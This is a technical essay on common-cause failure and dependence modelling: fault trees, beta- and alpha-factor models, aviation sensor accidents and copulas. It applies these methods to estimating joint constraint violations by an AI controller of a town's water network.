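Rausand and Lundteigen draw a fault tree for two pressure sensors that fail to detect high pressure. The sensors may fail for separate reasons, or they may fail together because solids plug the tap they share or someone has miscalibrated both. Suppose the town adds a second sensor on the same tap, and the policy stops safely whenever the two disagree. If each sensor is biased separately on 1 day in 10,000, and a shared fault affects both on 1 day in 100,000, both are wrong on about 1 day in 100,000. The second sensor therefore reduces the risk tenfold, compared with 10,000-fold if the sensors failed independently.

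### What the fault list needs and misses

To build such a tree, engineers need a list of faults, with the probability of each and the constraints it breaks. The probabilities are hard to obtain. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the sensor is biased on no more than 1 day in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 independent days without a fault, or 82 years of records from one sensor. A hundred similar sensors could supply the same number of days in ten months, if their faults are independent and someone checks the sensors against other gauges. The monitor's log cannot be used for this, because biased days look like any others in it.

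The tree also omits every fault that nobody has thought of. For example, a technician may have swapped the labels of two sensors, or a server may be passing on yesterday's readings. Adding a forgotten fault can only raise the probability of the top event, so an incomplete tree makes joint failure look less likely than it is. Similarly, He and Yu prove that their count of root faults never rises when someone discovers another shared source.

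Rausand and Lundteigen suggest modelling specific shared causes where data on them exist, and adding a general event for the rest. Engineers can estimate the probability of that event with a beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures whose cause disables the whole group.

### One vane on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had a software function, MCAS, that could push the nose down automatically. According to Aviation Safety Network, Boeing added it to prevent stalls under specific conditions, but one falsely high angle-of-attack reading could trigger it repeatedly. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board, according to AP's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019).

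The official *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, covers the certification of MCAS, the crew's actions and the maintenance. KNKT concluded that MCAS was vulnerable to false readings because it relied on a single sensor, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*.

The same false angle affected more than MCAS. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* describes the start of a second 737 MAX accident. Ten seconds after the pilots raised the nose for take-off, the left sensor's reading became wrong and set off the stall warning that shakes the control column. The captain's displayed speed fell from 170 to 156 knots, and the steering guidance bar moved to 10 degrees below the horizon. The minimum speed marked on his display rose to 170 knots, 9 knots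 above the aircraft's actual speed. Boeing's notice to pilots, *Boeing Bulletin*, lists nine indications and effects that a false angle can cause, including loss of the autopilot and alerts that speed or altitude readings disagree.

The 737 has two angle-of-attack sensors, but the second couldn't protect a function that used only the first. Comparing the two would have revealed a disagreement, though not which sensor was wrong. Detecting the disagreement is enough when the aircraft can safely fly without the function. The bulletin mentions a disagreement warning, available only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack indicator.

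The pilots were also meant to be a backup. AirlineRatings reports that Boeing followed official guidance in assuming they would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds, and that the Lion Air crew took longer. This backup shared an input with MCAS. The false angle reading that led MCAS to move the nose also set off many cockpit warnings, and a crew facing nine symptoms may reasonably look for several faults.

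### Two frozen sensors against one that worked

A system with three sensors can take a majority vote. The Airbus A320 has three angle-of-attack sensors. One A320, operating as XL Airways Germany flight 888T, crashed into the Mediterranean on 27 November 2008, killing all seven people on board. *Accident on 27 November 2008 off the coast of Canet-Plage (66)* (BEA, 2010) is the French investigation agency's official account. *Hands across the sea* (David and Sartorius, 2011), by two of the agency's investigators, describes the sequence of events.

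Three days before the flight, workers rinsed dust off the aircraft without covering the angle-of-attack sensors. Water got into the casings, froze during the cruise and stuck two of the three sensors at the same value. This disabled the protections against flying at too high an angle of attack, and the cockpit displayed the wrong speeds for their activation. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the crew didn't know about the ice. They had decided to demonstrate the protections at only about 4,000 feet, so they let the aircraft slow down and waited for the protections to activate.

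The stall warning sounded near the correct angle, which David and Sartorius take as a sign that the third sensor was working. The captain added thrust and lowered the nose. But the automatic trim had moved the horizontal stabiliser fully towards nose-up while the aircraft was slowing down, and the flight-control system then switched to a mode without automatic trim. The nose rose past 50 degrees, and the captain lost control.

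The investigators also found that the sensors could be installed differently in waterproofing tests than on the aircraft. They don't consider this a cause of the accident, but it is a reason to be cautious about fault rates measured on a test bench. If the tests examine one sensor at a time, those rates would also be little help in estimating the risk from a single rinse that reaches two sensors.

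*A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014* describes the voting more directly in a later incident, which the crew survived. Two sensors had frozen, and a flight-control computer rejected data from the third air-data unit because its sensor, which was still working, disagreed with them. The aircraft's fault message named the working sensor. The US Federal Aviation Administration later ordered airlines to replace certain angle-of-attack sensors on the A320 family, citing an A321 on which two blocked sensors had activated the protection.

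The frozen sensors prevented the protection from activating on flight 888T but triggered it needlessly on the A321. A stuck pressure sensor in the town could likewise make the pressure either too high or too low. Suppose it sticks at 4 bar, and the policy's target is 4.5 bar in the morning and 3.5 bar at night. In the morning the policy keeps raising the pressure, which endangers the cast-iron main, and at night it keeps lowering it, which endangers the hospital. These two violations would normally occur on different days, but a stuck sensor can cause both on the same day.

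A majority vote works well against independent faults. If each of three pressure sensors is wrong on 1 day in 10,000, at least two are wrong together on about 3 days in 100 million. If careless maintenance also makes two of them stick at the same value on 1 day in 100,000, false majorities become more than 300 times as frequent.

Even then, when one sensor disagrees with the other two, it is the faulty one about 97 per cent of the time. The town could accept those odds for a decision about pumping costs. For decisions that affect the hospital or the cast-iron main, the policy could instead choose a pump setting that is safe whichever reading is correct, and call an operator if there is none.

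## The beta-factor model and its successors

A fault tree leaves out any shared cause that nobody has thought of. Since the 1970s, nuclear engineers have allowed for such causes by estimating what fraction of failures have a shared cause, without identifying the causes.

### Causes that have no event of their own

A nuclear plant has several pumps or generators for each vital job, so that it can safely lose one. Its fault trees include the links that engineers can see in the design, such as two pumps on the same power supply, but leave out many other conditions that make redundant parts fail together. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018) gives the example of a poor maintenance process. That process is part of the organisation, so it does not appear in a list of parts that can break. Analysts cannot list every mistake that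 bad maintenance might lead to, but they can count how often redundant parts have failed together.

After a pump fails, plant operators have often tried to show that the failure was isolated by testing the other pumps and finding that they worked. The NRC's position is that a successful test doesn't reduce the potential for a common cause, since whatever allowed the first pump to fail could have affected the others too. Likewise, if nineteen constraints held on the day the town's hospital lost pressure, the cause may still have been one that could violate them all. The NRC admits that its treatment can underestimate or overestimate the risk.

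### One number for the shared part

K. N. Fleming introduced the simplest model in 1975, and Rausand and Lundteigen think it is still the one that engineers use most across industries. It splits a component's failure probability q into two parts:

q = (1 − β)q + βq

The component fails independently with probability (1 − β)q, and a shared event disables the whole group with probability βq. The *beta factor* β is therefore the fraction of the component's failures caused by shared events.

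Suppose each of two backup pumps fails to start with probability q = 0.001, and β is 0.1. The probability that both fail is about

βq + [(1 − β)q]² = 0.0001 + 0.00000081

or roughly 1 in 10,000. If the pumps failed independently, it would be 1 in a million. More than 99 per cent of the double failures come from the shared event.

Adding a third pump barely helps, because the shared event disables all three. The probability of losing every pump stays at about 1 in 10,000, whereas it would fall to 1 in a billion if the pumps failed independently. Rausand and Lundteigen point out that the shared term is the same regardless of how many of the redundant units the system needs. To make the system much safer, engineers have to lower β, for example by putting the pumps in separate rooms or buying different makes.

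### Models in which part of the group survives

A real shared cause may break two pumps out of three. The *alpha-factor model*, which Ali Mosleh and Nathan Siu proposed in 1987 and the NRC now uses, has a separate number for each possible size of failure. If nₖ is the number of recorded failure events that involved exactly k of the m components in a group, then

αₖ = nₖ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ)

so α₂ is the fraction of events in which exactly two components failed. To use these fractions in a fault tree, an analyst needs Qₖ, the probability that one particular set of k components fails together and the rest survive. For *staggered testing*, in which the crew tests the components one at a time on a rota, the formula is

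Qₖ = αₖ q / C(m − 1, k − 1)

The denominator is the number of sets of size k that include a given component. In a group of three pumps, for example, each pump belongs to two pairs.

In an invented example, three pumps each have q = 0.001, with α₁ = 0.95, α₂ = 0.03 and α₃ = 0.02. Each pair fails together with probability 0.03 × 0.001 / 2, or 0.000015, and all three fail together with probability 0.00002. For any one pump, the probabilities of failing alone (0.00095), in one of its two pairs (0.00003) and with both others (0.00002) add up to q.

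The *multiple Greek letter model* describes the same thing as a chain of conditional probabilities. β is the probability that a failed component shares its failure with at least one other, γ is the probability that such a shared failure also includes a third, and later Greek letters continue the pattern. In the example, β is 0.05 and γ is 0.4. Under staggered testing, an analyst can convert either set of numbers into the other. Idaho National Laboratory's *CCF Parameter Estimates* gives the figures for American nuclear plants in both forms.

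Both models need another parameter for each component added to the group. The *binomial failure rate model*, which Vesely proposed in 1977, avoids this by assuming that shocks strike the group at random times and that each component fails in a shock with the same probability p, independently of the others. The town where storms come on 1 per cent of days and break each constraint with probability 0.1 is an example. The model has only three parameters, even for a group of twenty: the frequency of shocks, p, and the rate of separate failures. Later versions add a second kind of shock in which every component fails.

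Albert Marshall and Ingram Olkin had published a more general model in 1967. In the *Marshall-Olkin model*, every possible set of components has its own shock, which arrives at its own constant rate and breaks exactly that set. For two components with lifetimes T₁ and T₂,

P(T₁ > s and T₂ > t) = exp(−λ₁s − λ₂t − λ₁₂ max(s, t))

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the rates of the shocks that break one component and λ₁₂ is the rate of the shock that breaks both. The beta-factor model is the special case in which only the single shocks and the shock to the whole group ever occur. Unlike the other models, Marshall-Olkin doesn't require the components to be alike, so it could describe a cause that threatens the hospital and the school but not the river. However, twenty constraints would need 1,048,575 rates.

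### From failure reports to estimates

Analysts at Idaho National Laboratory maintain the NRC's database of common-cause failures by searching the plants' reports and coding each event they find. They record the cause and rate how fully each component in the group failed on a scale from 0 to 1. They also assign two more numbers, one for how close together in time the failures occurred and one for how confident they are that the failures shared a cause.

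*Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates* (Degonish, 2026) lists the coded events for emergency diesel generators. In one event, poor maintenance stopped one of five generators while it was running and slightly degraded the other four. The failed generator scored 1 and the others scored 0.1 each. To get figures for pairs, an analyst imagines drawing two of the five at random. Four of the ten possible pairs include the failed generator, and in those the second generator counts as failed with probability 0.1. In the other six, both count as failed with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. The event therefore adds 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.01, or 0.046, to the count of double failures.

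For generators that fail to start, the database has one double failure and about 145 single failures between 2006 and 2020, which gives a raw α₂ of 0.0068. Analysts combine these counts with a prior drawn from many kinds of equipment, which raises the estimate to 0.0087. The prior is equivalent to about 23 failures, roughly 0.5 of them double. It matters more when there are fewer events. Generators that start but then fail to take up their load had only 0.17 of a double failure in 15 years. The published method raises their α₂ from a raw value of about 0.001 to 0.0032, so most of the estimate comes from other equipment.

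The way a plant tests its generators also affects the result. If the crew tests both generators of a pair at the same time, each test offers two chances of finding a single failure but only one of finding a double failure. Double failures are then a smaller fraction of the events than they would be under staggered testing, and the formula has to correct for this:

Qₖ = k αₖ q / [αₜ C(m − 1, k − 1)], where αₜ = α₁ + 2α₂ + … + mαₘ

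With α₂ = 0.0087 and Degonish's failure probability of 0.00222 for one generator, the probability that both fail together is 1.9 in 100,000 if the recorded events came from staggered tests and 3.8 in 100,000 if they came from simultaneous ones. The paper's last table shows half the second figure, apparently because the calculation left out the factor k. The database doesn't record which kind of test revealed each failure. Staggered testing is a fair assumption for diesel generators, because the plants' operating rules require checking the other generator within 24 hours of a failure.

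The most recent official figures, from Ma and Kvarfordt (2022) in *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update*, cover 2006 to 2020. In *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) plan the next update for 2026 and quote an α₂ of 0.0107 for motor-driven pumps that fail to start. For a pair under staggered testing, α₂ equals β, so the textbook β of 0.1 is about nine times too high for these pumps.

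The fraction depends on the cause of the failure. For the same pumps, α₂ is 0.0347 among failures caused by the environment, such as heat or debris, 0.0194 among those caused by people, and 0.0152 among those caused by design. The fraction also depends on the type of equipment. Ma and colleagues computed separate priors for each type. The priors for strainers, which filter water, were two to three times higher than the general prior, while those for pumps and generators were 40 to 70 per cent lower.

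American plants recorded 32.8 common-cause events a year between 1997 and 2001 but only 3.3 a year between 2017 and 2020. The decline is good for safety but makes the parameters harder to estimate. Only five plants have two or more turbine-driven pumps for auxiliary feedwater, and in 15 years these pumps had no common-cause failure and at most one failure of any kind. The parameter values that Ma and Kvarfordt publish for them equal the prior or are very close to it. The Electric Power Research Institute (2026) warns that priors also dominate many of the estimates for separate causes.

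### A score when there is no record

A new design has no failures to count, so engineers often choose β with a checklist. Part 6 of IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, includes one with 37 yes-or-no questions about measures against shared failures. Each "yes" earns points, and a table converts the total into a β between 0.5 and 5 per cent for the electronics that process sensor signals, or between 1 and 10 per cent for sensors and devices such as valves.

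Rausand and Lundteigen report that even designers find some questions ambiguous, that the standard doesn't explain the scores, and that a team that improves its answer to one or two questions may see no change in β. Govardhan Rao's thesis, *Towards An Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems* (2026), finds that the method often gives values that are too cautious. In the railway records it examines, common-cause failures came mainly from the way people operated the equipment, while the standard puts more weight on design. Twenty of the 37 questions are about physical design, and ten are about people and procedures.

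The way the scores combine also affects β. One older method multiplies nineteen scores between 0 and 1 to get β. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues point out in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (2022) that a system with almost no defences, with eighteen scores of 0.99 and one of 0.1, gets a β of only 0.083. If the last score were also 0.99, β would be 0.83.

Shorthill and colleagues needed a β for software in nuclear control systems, where there are almost no records of shared failures. They started from Humphreys's 1987 checklist, which adds up scores for eight factors, such as separation and training, and gives a β between 0.001 for the best possible marks and 0.3 for the worst. For software they raised the upper end to 0.999, because identical programs with identical inputs will nearly always fail together. If an assessor can defend almost any value between 0 and 1, the resulting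 β mostly reflects the assessor's opinion.

### Applying β to the twenty constraints

In the water network, q is the certified 0.001 and the group is all twenty constraints. With β = 0.1, a shared event breaks everything on 1 day in 10,000, and each constraint fails for its own reasons with probability 0.0009. The probability of at least one violation is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)(1 − 0.0009)²⁰

or about 1.8 per cent. The probability of five or more is about 0.01 per cent, practically all of it from the shared event. That is the same as with the biased sensor, and a fortieth of the 0.4 per cent that the certificates allow in the worst case.

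β is a fraction of violations and not of incidents, which makes a large difference in a group of twenty. On an average day the town can expect 0.018 separate violations and 0.0001 shared events, so there are 180 single incidents for every shared one. If engineers looked through a log and found that one incident in ten had broken all twenty constraints, β would be 0.69. Ten such incidents contain 29 violations, and 20 of them come from the shared one.

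The town can keep the shared part at a tenth of each constraint's violations and change only how the shared events strike:

| Shared events | At least one | Five or more | All twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (independence) | 1.98% | 1.5 in 100 billion | 10⁻⁶⁰ |
| One event breaks all twenty | 1.79% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Each shock breaks any constraint with probability 0.3 | 1.82% | 0.025% | 10⁻¹⁴ |
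| Four separate events, each breaking five | 1.82% | 0.04% | 10⁻¹⁶ |

The second row is the beta-factor model, the third a binomial failure rate model with a shock on 1 day in 3,000, and the fourth a simple Marshall-Olkin model. The beta-factor model gives the highest figure for "all twenty" but the lowest of the three models with shared events for "five or more". Its shared event violates all twenty constraints on one day, and those twenty violations could have made four days with five each.

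The beta-factor figure for "five or more" violations can be too low by a factor of about four at most, provided the shared fraction is right, but it can be too high by much more. If the shared events only broke constraints in pairs, five violations in one day would require several coincidences and would almost never happen.

### How constraints differ from pumps

Each parameter in these models is a ratio measured on one set of equipment and applied to another. O'Connor and Mosleh, in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*, write that an analyst who does this must assume that the ratio carries over to the new system, that the components are interchangeable, and that every cause of failure can spread through the whole group.

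Two pumps of the same make in the same room come close to meeting these conditions. The hospital's minimum pressure and the cast-iron main's maximum pressure do not meet them, because most causes that endanger one protect the other. A stuck sensor could violate both constraints on the same day, but a power cut could not. If no single event can violate all twenty constraints, the true probability of violating them all together is close to zero, and the figure of 1 in 10,000 is an artefact of the beta-factor model.

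Even in nuclear plants, most recorded events do not fit the all-or-nothing assumption. Ma and colleagues' counts for 1997 to 2020 add up to 405 common-cause events, of which only 69 were "complete", meaning that the whole group failed. The rest were partial, as when one of three generators kept working. Most of these groups had only a few members, and a shared cause seems even less likely to affect every member of a group of twenty.

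Another problem arises when the certificates give different violation probabilities. Suppose the figure is 0.001 for the hospital's constraint and 0.00001 for the dialysis clinic's. An event that breaks both can't have a probability above 0.00001, or the clinic's certificate would be false. Taking a tenth of the hospital's figure gives 0.0001, ten times that limit. Rausand and Lundteigen describe the usual remedy, applying β to the geometric mean of the two figures, here 0.0001. With β = 0.1, the shared event then accounts for every violation at the clinic, and with any larger β it exceeds the clinic's total. They recommend the method only when the probabilities are of similar size.

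Smaller groups make the model more realistic. O'Connor and Mosleh estimate a separate ratio for each thing that components share, such as a location, a maintenance team or an installation procedure. In their invented example, two pumps that share a maintenance team and a location have an α₂ of 0.039, while two pumps that share only an installation procedure have an α₂ of 0.001. Shorthill and colleagues use a version of the beta-factor model that lets a component belong to several groups, each with its own β.

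The town could do the same. Suppose 4 per cent of each constraint's violations come from events that break all twenty constraints, and 6 per cent from events that break the five supplied by one of the four pumping stations. The probability of five or more violations is then 0.00004 + 4 × 0.00006, or 0.028 per cent. This is nearly three times the probability with a single group, although the total β is still 0.1.

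Nobody has the data to choose these fractions. Nuclear analysts can draw on decades of reports from many plants, but they still struggle to estimate failures of more than two or three components, according to *Finding a Minimally Informative Dirichlet Prior Distribution Using Least Squares*. No comparable database of joint violations exists for AI policies, and the experiments on learned world models described earlier either reported each constraint separately or had only one. If β were 0.1, the town would see a shared event about once in 27 years. A Bayesian estimate with no observed events would return the prior, as it did for the feedwater pumps, but the prior for the pumps was based on similar machines.

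Nuclear practice gives a reason not to rely on β alone for an AI controller. Ma and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of shared failure in digital control systems. When redundant copies of the same software fail together, the usual ratios may apply. When one digital fault affects several pieces of equipment, possibly with different functions, they want analysts to model the dependence explicitly. A fault in a single AI policy that controls the valves, pumps and chlorine for twenty stakeholders is of the second kind. The model should therefore include explicit events for the policy, its sensors and its power supply, and use a beta factor for the remaining causes.

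### Whether q already contains the shared cause

Nuclear engineers usually take q from operating records. A pump that failed because of bad maintenance appears in those records whether or not its neighbour failed too, so q already includes the shared failures. Splitting q into (1 − β)q and βq leaves the total unchanged.

A certificate, as with the biased sensor, covers a shared cause only if the world model includes it. If so, the town can carve the shared part out of the certified 0.001 in the same way. If not, the town must add it:

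q + βq = 0.001 + 0.0001 = 0.0011

Every constraint now has a higher violation probability than its certificate allows. The probability of at least one violation is 1.99 per cent instead of 1.79, while that of five or more stays at about 0.01 per cent. (If β is strictly the fraction of *all* violations, including those that the certificate misses, the shared part is βq/(1 − β), or 0.00011.)

Adding βq still assumes that the probability of the missing cause is proportional to q, and there is no reason to expect this. Stricter certificates would lower βq, but not the probability of a flood that the model omits. For omitted causes, it is better to estimate the probability of the shared event, c, directly, as with the chance that the whole model is wrong. The probability of five or more violations is then roughly βq + c, where βq covers the shared causes inside the model.

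### Using β as a sensitivity test

For all these faults, the model has one strong argument in its favour, which is that an analyst who multiplies the certificates is also using a beta factor. Its value is zero, and the results are extremely sensitive to it:

| β | At least one | Five or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.98% | 1.5 in 100 billion |
| 0.001 | 1.98% | 1 in a million |
| 0.01 | 1.96% | 1 in 100,000 |
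| 0.1 | 1.79% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 |

A β of 1.5 in 100 million would double the probability of five or more violations compared with independence. Anyone who uses the independent figure therefore has to argue that fewer than about one violation in 70 million comes from a cause that violates every constraint. The lowest value on Humphreys' scale for hardware, which requires top marks for every factor, is more than 60,000 times that β, so the case for rejecting independence hardly depends on the quality of the data on β.

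The table doesn't give the town's actual risk, but it shows which values of β would change a decision. *A robust Bayesian approach to modeling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* similarly presents a sensitivity analysis for common-cause failure rates that reflects the analyst's own uncertainty. If the town cares only about whether any violation occurs, β hardly matters below 0.1. If it wants the probability of five or more violations to be at most one in a million, its present certificates suffice only if β is at most 0.001. An assessor could hardly give the twenty constraints the best marks for separation and diversity, because they all depend on one policy and one world model.

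With β = 0.1, the same target requires certificates of 0.00001 each. If the shared causes might break the constraints in groups of five, the certificates must be four times stricter, at 0.0000025. Even then, a believable upper limit of 0.1 on β allows certificates ten times looser than the 0.00000025 required when the town knows nothing about the dependence. All these figures are calculated with c = 0, so any risk from causes outside the model must be added.

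## Copulas and the choice of a dependence model

The beta-factor model and its successors represent only whether a constraint was violated. In the water network, most violations happen because some quantity has fallen too far, and the operators can also measure how close it came on days without a violation. If the hospital needs a pressure of 2 bar and gets 2.3, its *safety margin* is 0.3 bar. The policy violates the constraint when the margin falls below zero, so violations lie in the lower tail of the margin's distribution. A *copula* describes how several margins vary together, separately from how each varies by itself.

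### Sklar's theorem

Let X be the hospital's margin tomorrow and Y the school's. Let F(x) be the probability that X is at most x, and G(y) the probability that Y is at most y. If the certificates are exactly right, F(0) = G(0) = 0.001.

The margin's distribution function converts it to a rank between 0 and 1. On a day when the hospital's rank is 0.2, its margin is lower than on 80 per cent of days. If the margin varies continuously, every rank is equally likely. A copula C(u, v) is the joint distribution function of two such ranks. It gives the probability that the hospital's rank is at most u and the school's is at most v.

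Sklar proved the basic theorem in 1959. In the form given by Larsson (2008), in *Tail Properties of Multivariate Archimedean Copulas*, every joint distribution has a copula for which

P(X ≤ x and Y ≤ y) = C(F(x), G(y))

and there is only one such copula if both margins are continuous. Conversely, any copula combined with any two single distributions gives a valid joint distribution. Setting x = y = 0 gives the probability that the policy violates both constraints, C(0.001, 0.001). The certificates supply the two numbers in the brackets but not the function C.

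If two variables are independent, their copula is C(u, v) = uv, so when u and v are both 0.001, the joint probability is one in a million. The largest possible copula is min(u, v), which gives the upper Fréchet bound of 0.001. Converting pressure from bar to metres of water doesn't change the copula, because it doesn't change the ranks.

### The same rank correlation with a 250-fold difference

The *Clayton copula* has one parameter, θ, and for θ > 0 it describes positive dependence:

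C(u, v) = (u^(−θ) + v^(−θ) − 1)^(−1/θ)

With θ = 1 and both violation probabilities at 0.001, the joint probability is 1/(1000 + 1000 − 1) = 1/1999, or about 5 in 10,000. If the hospital loses pressure, the school does too about half the time.

Every copula has a *survival* version, which turns the ranks upside down so that the best days take the place of the worst. For two margins it is

Ĉ(u, v) = u + v − 1 + C(1 − u, 1 − v)

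For the Clayton copula with θ = 1 and u = v = p, this simplifies to 2p²/(1 + p), or about 2 in a million at p = 0.001. Both constraints now fail together about once in 1,400 years instead of once in five and a half years.

The two versions have the same *Kendall rank correlation*, because reversing the ranking of days at both the hospital and the school doesn't change how often the two rankings match. Kendall's coefficient is the probability that, of two days picked at random, the one with the better margin at the hospital also has the better margin at the school, minus the probability that it doesn't. For the Clayton copula it equals θ/(θ + 2), here one third, so the same day has the better margin at both places two-thirds of the time.

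An engineer who knows both violation probabilities and the rank correlation could therefore still be wrong about the joint probability by a factor of 250, because the rank correlation averages over all days and violations occur on only a few. The Clayton copula suits a town where a failing pump lowers both pressures at once. Its survival version suits a town where a wet week raises both margins together but the worst days at each site have mostly local causes.

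Malevergne and Sornette (2002), in *Tail Dependence of Factor Models*, also point out that the ordinary correlation coefficient captures only linear relationships and changes when the marginal distributions change, even if the copula stays the same.

### Tail dependence

The *coefficient of lower tail dependence* measures what happens at the bad end. It is the probability that one margin is among its worst fraction u of days, given that the other is, as u shrinks to zero:

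λ = lim C(u, u)/u as u → 0

For the Clayton copula with θ = 1, C(u, u)/u is 1/(2 − u), which tends to λ = 1/2 as u goes to zero. For its survival copula, the ratio is 2u/(1 + u), so λ = 0.

Two other families are widely used. The *Gaussian copula* converts two normally distributed scores with correlation ρ to ranks. The *Student t copula* divides both normal scores by the same random quantity before ranking them. When this divisor is small, both scores tend to be far from zero. A lower number of degrees of freedom, ν, makes the divisor vary more, which strengthens tail dependence.

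For both families, ρ = 0.5 gives a Kendall correlation of one third. The four copulas in the middle of this table therefore have the same rank correlation as well as the same violation probabilities of 0.001:

| Copula | Both violated, per million days | Chance that the school fails if the hospital does | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 1 | 0.1% | 0 |
| Survival Clayton, θ = 1 | 2 | 0.2% | 0 |
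| Gaussian, ρ = 0.5 | 54 | 5.4% | 0 |
| Student t, ρ = 0.5, ν = 4 | 260 | 26% | 0.25 |
| Clayton, θ = 1 | 500 | 50% | 0.5 |
| Highest possible | 1,000 | 100% | 1 |

The Gaussian copula has no tail dependence for any correlation below 1. Suppose the hospital's score is −x, far below its average of zero. The school's score is then normal with mean −ρx and standard deviation √(1 − ρ²). To be as low as the hospital's, it has to fall a further (1 − ρ)x, which is x√((1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)) standard deviations. This grows in proportion to x, so the chance of such a fall goes to zero as x increases. With ρ = 0.5, the extra fall is 1.8 standard deviations when a score of −x or lower is a 1-in-1,000 event, and 2.7 when it is a 1-in-a-million event.

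If the town tightens both constraints from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, the chance that the school fails when the hospital does stays at 50 per cent under the Clayton copula. Under the Gaussian copula it falls from 5.4 to 0.45 per cent, which is still about 4,500 times what it would be if the failures were independent. Malevergne and Sornette warn that a tail-dependence coefficient of zero doesn't mean that extreme events happen independently.

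Under a Student t copula with ρ = 0 and four degrees of freedom, two margins fail together about 80 times as often as independent ones, even though they are uncorrelated.

World-model builders may choose the tail dependence without noticing. Malevergne and Sornette study models in which a quantity is the sum of a shared factor, multiplied by β, and a separate disturbance. If the factor is normal, the quantity and the factor have no tail dependence, whatever the disturbance looks like. If both follow Student t distributions with ν degrees of freedom, and the disturbance has σ times the scale of the factor, then

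λ = 1/(1 + (σ/β)^ν)

which is one half when σ = β. They compared such predictions with daily share prices from 1962 to 2000. The predictions agreed well with how often individual shares had large losses during the market's ten worst, although the crash of October 1987 looked like an outlier. A model of the water network that draws regional demand and local disturbances from normal distributions, as many simple models would, and adds them up has a Gaussian copula and so no tail dependence.

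### Twenty margins and one hidden factor

The Clayton and Gaussian copulas extend to twenty constraints. In the simplest versions, each day has a hidden severity, and the violations are independent once the severity is known. On the worst 1 day in 1,000, each constraint fails with a probability of at least 37 per cent under the Clayton copula, 10 per cent under the Gaussian and only 0.7 per cent under the survival Clayton. This gives the following figures for the town, again with a Kendall correlation of one third in every pair except under independence:

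| Copula | At least one | Five or more | All twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 1.98% | 1.5 in 100 billion | 10⁻⁶⁰ |
| Survival Clayton | 1.96% | 1.7 in a billion | 2 × 10⁻⁴² |
| Gaussian | 1.46% | 0.027% | 6 in a billion |
| Clayton | 0.36% | 0.15% | 0.005% |

The two Clayton versions differ by a factor of 250 for a pair of violations and by a factor of nearly 900,000 for five or more. Even the Gaussian copula and the Clayton differ by a factor of more than five in the probability of five or more violations.

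### Credit risk before 2008

Banks relied on the Gaussian copula in this table to price *collateralised debt obligations*, or CDOs. A CDO pools many loans or credit risks and sells exposure to their losses in slices called tranches. *Credit Models and the Crisis* (Brigo, Pallavicini and Torresetti, 2009) describes a pool of 125 companies and a tranche that bears the losses between 3 and 6 per cent of the total. If the companies have equal weights and their creditors recover nothing, this tranche first loses money at the fourth default.

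Investors in such a tranche are in a similar position to a town with four tankers, because the tranche's value depends on how the defaults cluster. Traders modeled the dependence between defaults with a Gaussian copula, following a formula that David X. Li published in 2000. A pool of 125 companies has 7,750 pairs, each with its own correlation, but traders used the same value for all of them.

Traders inferred this correlation from the market price of a tranche. As Brigo and colleagues explain, a different tranche of the same pool gave a different correlation, so traders were using two incompatible loss distributions for the same companies. Under the most common way of quoting correlations, the model could even imply negative losses, as if some defaults had been reversed. An engineer could similarly conclude that a copula is wrong if it needs one correlation to reproduce how often pairs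 of constraints fail together and another for groups of five.

Some accounts blame the formula for the financial crisis. *WARNING* (2010) quotes a 2009 *Wired* article that calls it instrumental in bringing the world financial system to its knees. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) similarly argues that two mortgages on the same street share the same economic risks, which the model didn't properly account for. It says institutions wrote down $420 billion of the $621 billion in CDOs issued.

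Brigo and colleagues reject this account. They published their own criticisms in 2006, and practitioners held a conference in London that year called "Life after Copulas". More consistent models from that time already showed clusters in which a large part of the economy defaulted together. They also note that banks usually valued the CDOs built directly on large pools of loans with cruder methods, such as a single assumed default rate, and that the mortgage data were often poor. The documents for one very large pool listed the property type as unknown for more than 2 per cent of the properties.

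This defence shows that specialists knew about the problem, but not that banks acted on that knowledge. It also acknowledges that the market was still using the model in 2009, partly because nobody had a replacement that could run on a trading floor.

*What do I make of your Latinorum?* (2012) puts more weight on the data. Analysts had estimated the correlation from a short period in which house prices were rising, so joint defaults were very rare in the model. (It adds that other modellers were also responsible for the crisis.) A different copula fitted to the same years could have been just as misleading.

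In the town's example, either mistake is serious. If the true copula is Gaussian with ρ = 0.5 and an engineer uses 0.1, the calculated joint probability for a pair drops from 54 in a million to about 3 in a million, a factor of 19. If the engineer has the right rank correlation but uses a Gaussian copula when the true one is Clayton, the error is a factor of 9. I would therefore blame the estimate at least as much as the formula.

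### What violation records cannot show

If the town records only whether each constraint was violated, each day falls into one of four groups for the hospital's and school's constraints: both violated, only the hospital's, only the school's, or neither. The four probabilities add up to 1, so three are free, and the two certified probabilities leave only one number to describe the dependence.

A copula is a surface over the unit square, but the record of two yes-or-no events fixes its height at only one point inside the square. Sklar's theorem guarantees a single copula only for continuous quantities. *An essay on copula modelling for discrete random vectors* (Geenens, 2019) shows that a copula for yes-or-no events means little, because even if two events are exactly independent, copulas of many different shapes fit them perfectly, including some that describe dependence.

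He would rather use the one available number directly, in the form of the *odds ratio*:

P(both) × P(neither) / (P(only hospital) × P(only school))

It is 1 for independent violations, about 2 for the survival Clayton copula above and about 2,000 for the Clayton.

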